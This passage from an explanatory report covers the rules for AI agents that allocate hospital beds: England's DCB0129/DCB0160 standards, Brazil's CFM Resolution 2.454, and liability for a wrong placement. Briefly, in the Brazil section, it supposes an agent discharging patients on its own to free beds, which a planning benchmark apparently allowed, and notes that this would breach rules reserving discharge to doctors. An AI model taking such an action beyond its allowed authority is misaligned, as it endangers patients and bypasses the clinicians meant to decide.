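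JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that marketing claims about clinical decision-making or time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A company that sells its agent as a way to "find the sickest patient in seconds" would therefore struggle to argue that it is administrative software.

### England's clinical risk standards

In England, two safety standards apply to health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their systems. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018, and gives their legal basis as section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management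 standards*, describes compliance as a legal requirement.

The Safety Critical Systems Club says the standards cover systems from electronic patient records to decision-support tools. All three versions of the bed agent would therefore almost certainly fall under them. The manufacturer and the hospital must each assess the clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer.

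One hazard of a bed agent would be that a patient with suspected influenza is placed in a shared room. The manufacturer could add a missing isolation rule, but the hospital would have to deal with bed requests that leave out a flu swab. Each would have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessing hazards this way suits bed allocation better than asking whether the software is a medical device, because even a list of free beds can cause harm if it is wrong.

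However, the standards are older than today's language-model agents. NHS England is reviewing them, partly because of AI, and held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 (*Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 2026). The 2018 versions apply until it publishes replacements. An agent that assesses clinical urgency may also have to comply with UK medical-device law.

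### Brazil's rules for doctors, and the nurse at the desk

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which regulates doctors, adopted Resolution 2.454 on AI in February 2026. It took effect in late August, 180 days after publication, and also applies to systems that were already in use or development. The resolution explicitly includes AI used in health management, so it extends to bed allocation (CFM, 2026).

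The resolution requires hospitals to assess a system's risk before using it. Low-risk systems include administrative tools, such as appointment scheduling, whose errors cause delays or inconvenience at most. Medium-risk systems support important clinical or operational decisions but don't carry them out by themselves, so a professional can catch mistakes. High-risk systems directly influence critical medical decisions or take automated actions with significant clinical consequences. The resolution also mentions an "unacceptable" level, but the annex that should define it describes only the other three.

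Under these rules, a person's approval can lower the risk class, which the Commission's draft does not allow. An agent that waits for a nurse to confirm each move could be medium risk, while one that moves patients by itself would probably be high risk if a mistake could expose somebody to infection. The medium class is based on the assumption that the responsible doctor and other controls will stop errors from harming patients, which the hospital would need to test.

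The resolution lets doctors refuse a system that lacks adequate scientific validation and switch off one they consider unsuitable, though they take responsibility for that decision. Hospitals may not penalise doctors who act properly for rejecting a system's advice, or set targets that override doctors' judgement. These rights apply only to doctors, but the person using a bed agent in Brazil is often a nurse, and nurses have their own councils. A hospital should therefore give its bed office nurses the same protection.

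Under Resolution 2.416 of the CFM (2024), only doctors may decide on admission and discharge. An agent that discharged patients by itself to free beds, as the planning benchmark allowed, would breach this rule.

The duty to inform patients is less clear. One article gives patients a right to know when AI provides "relevant" support in their care, while another requires doctors to tell them about any use of AI and explain it. Read strictly, the second would require someone to tell a patient that a chatbot had found their room. Patients can also refuse AI, so the bed office needs a way to assign their beds without it.

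Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) requires a hospital that uses its own AI systems to set up a medically led committee on AI and telemedicine, and makes the hospital's technical director responsible for oversight. The law firm Machado Meyer, in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* (2026), calls the council's authority over the development and governance of AI "questionable". A developer might therefore challenge some of these requirements in court, though the duties on individual doctors are harder to challenge.

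In Brazil, medical device rules and data protection law apply separately. The health regulator, Anvisa, exempts software used exclusively for administrative and financial management from its rules on medical software. An agent that lists beds probably has a stronger claim to this exemption than one that ranks patients. The general data protection law classifies health data as sensitive and lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. A patient moved by an agent acting alone would have a good argument for such a review.

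### Who answers for a wrong placement

Suppose staff follow the agent's advice and put the woman with influenza in a shared room, and the patient beside her becomes seriously ill. The emergency nurse didn't mention the swab, the developer didn't make the agent ask about pending tests, the hospital approved the agent without testing it on such cases, and the bed manager clicked "Book". None of the rules described so far divides the blame between these four.

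The CFM's resolution comes closest to settling who is liable. A doctor remains fully responsible for medical acts performed with the help of AI. A doctor who shows diligent, critical and ethical use has a right to protection from undue liability for failures attributable exclusively to the system. This protection is narrow, because wrong placements tend to have several causes, and it doesn't cover the nurse. The resolution's explanatory statement adds that professionals and institutions are accountable for decisions made with AI, that injured patients should receive full compensation, and that developers or suppliers may also be liable. The resolution sets out principles but no method of dividing the cost, and civil and criminal courts would apply the general law.

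The EU's AI Act imposes duties and penalties but doesn't determine who compensates the neighbour. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software. The neighbour would still have to show that the agent was defective. That would be easier if the developer had left out the isolation rule than if the hospital had never given the agent the swab result. Claims over mistakes by the hospital or its staff depend on national law.

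England's standards don't decide compensation claims either, though the safety documents could be important evidence. If the hospital had listed missing swabs as a hazard and done nothing about them, it would struggle to blame the bed manager. In the United States, negligence and product liability are mostly matters of state law, and an exclusion from FDA regulation doesn't by itself protect a hospital or developer from being sued.

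A contract between the hospital and the developer can set how they will share the cost of a claim, but it normally can't take away an injured patient's right to sue either of them. It should also require the developer to hand over the agent's logs.
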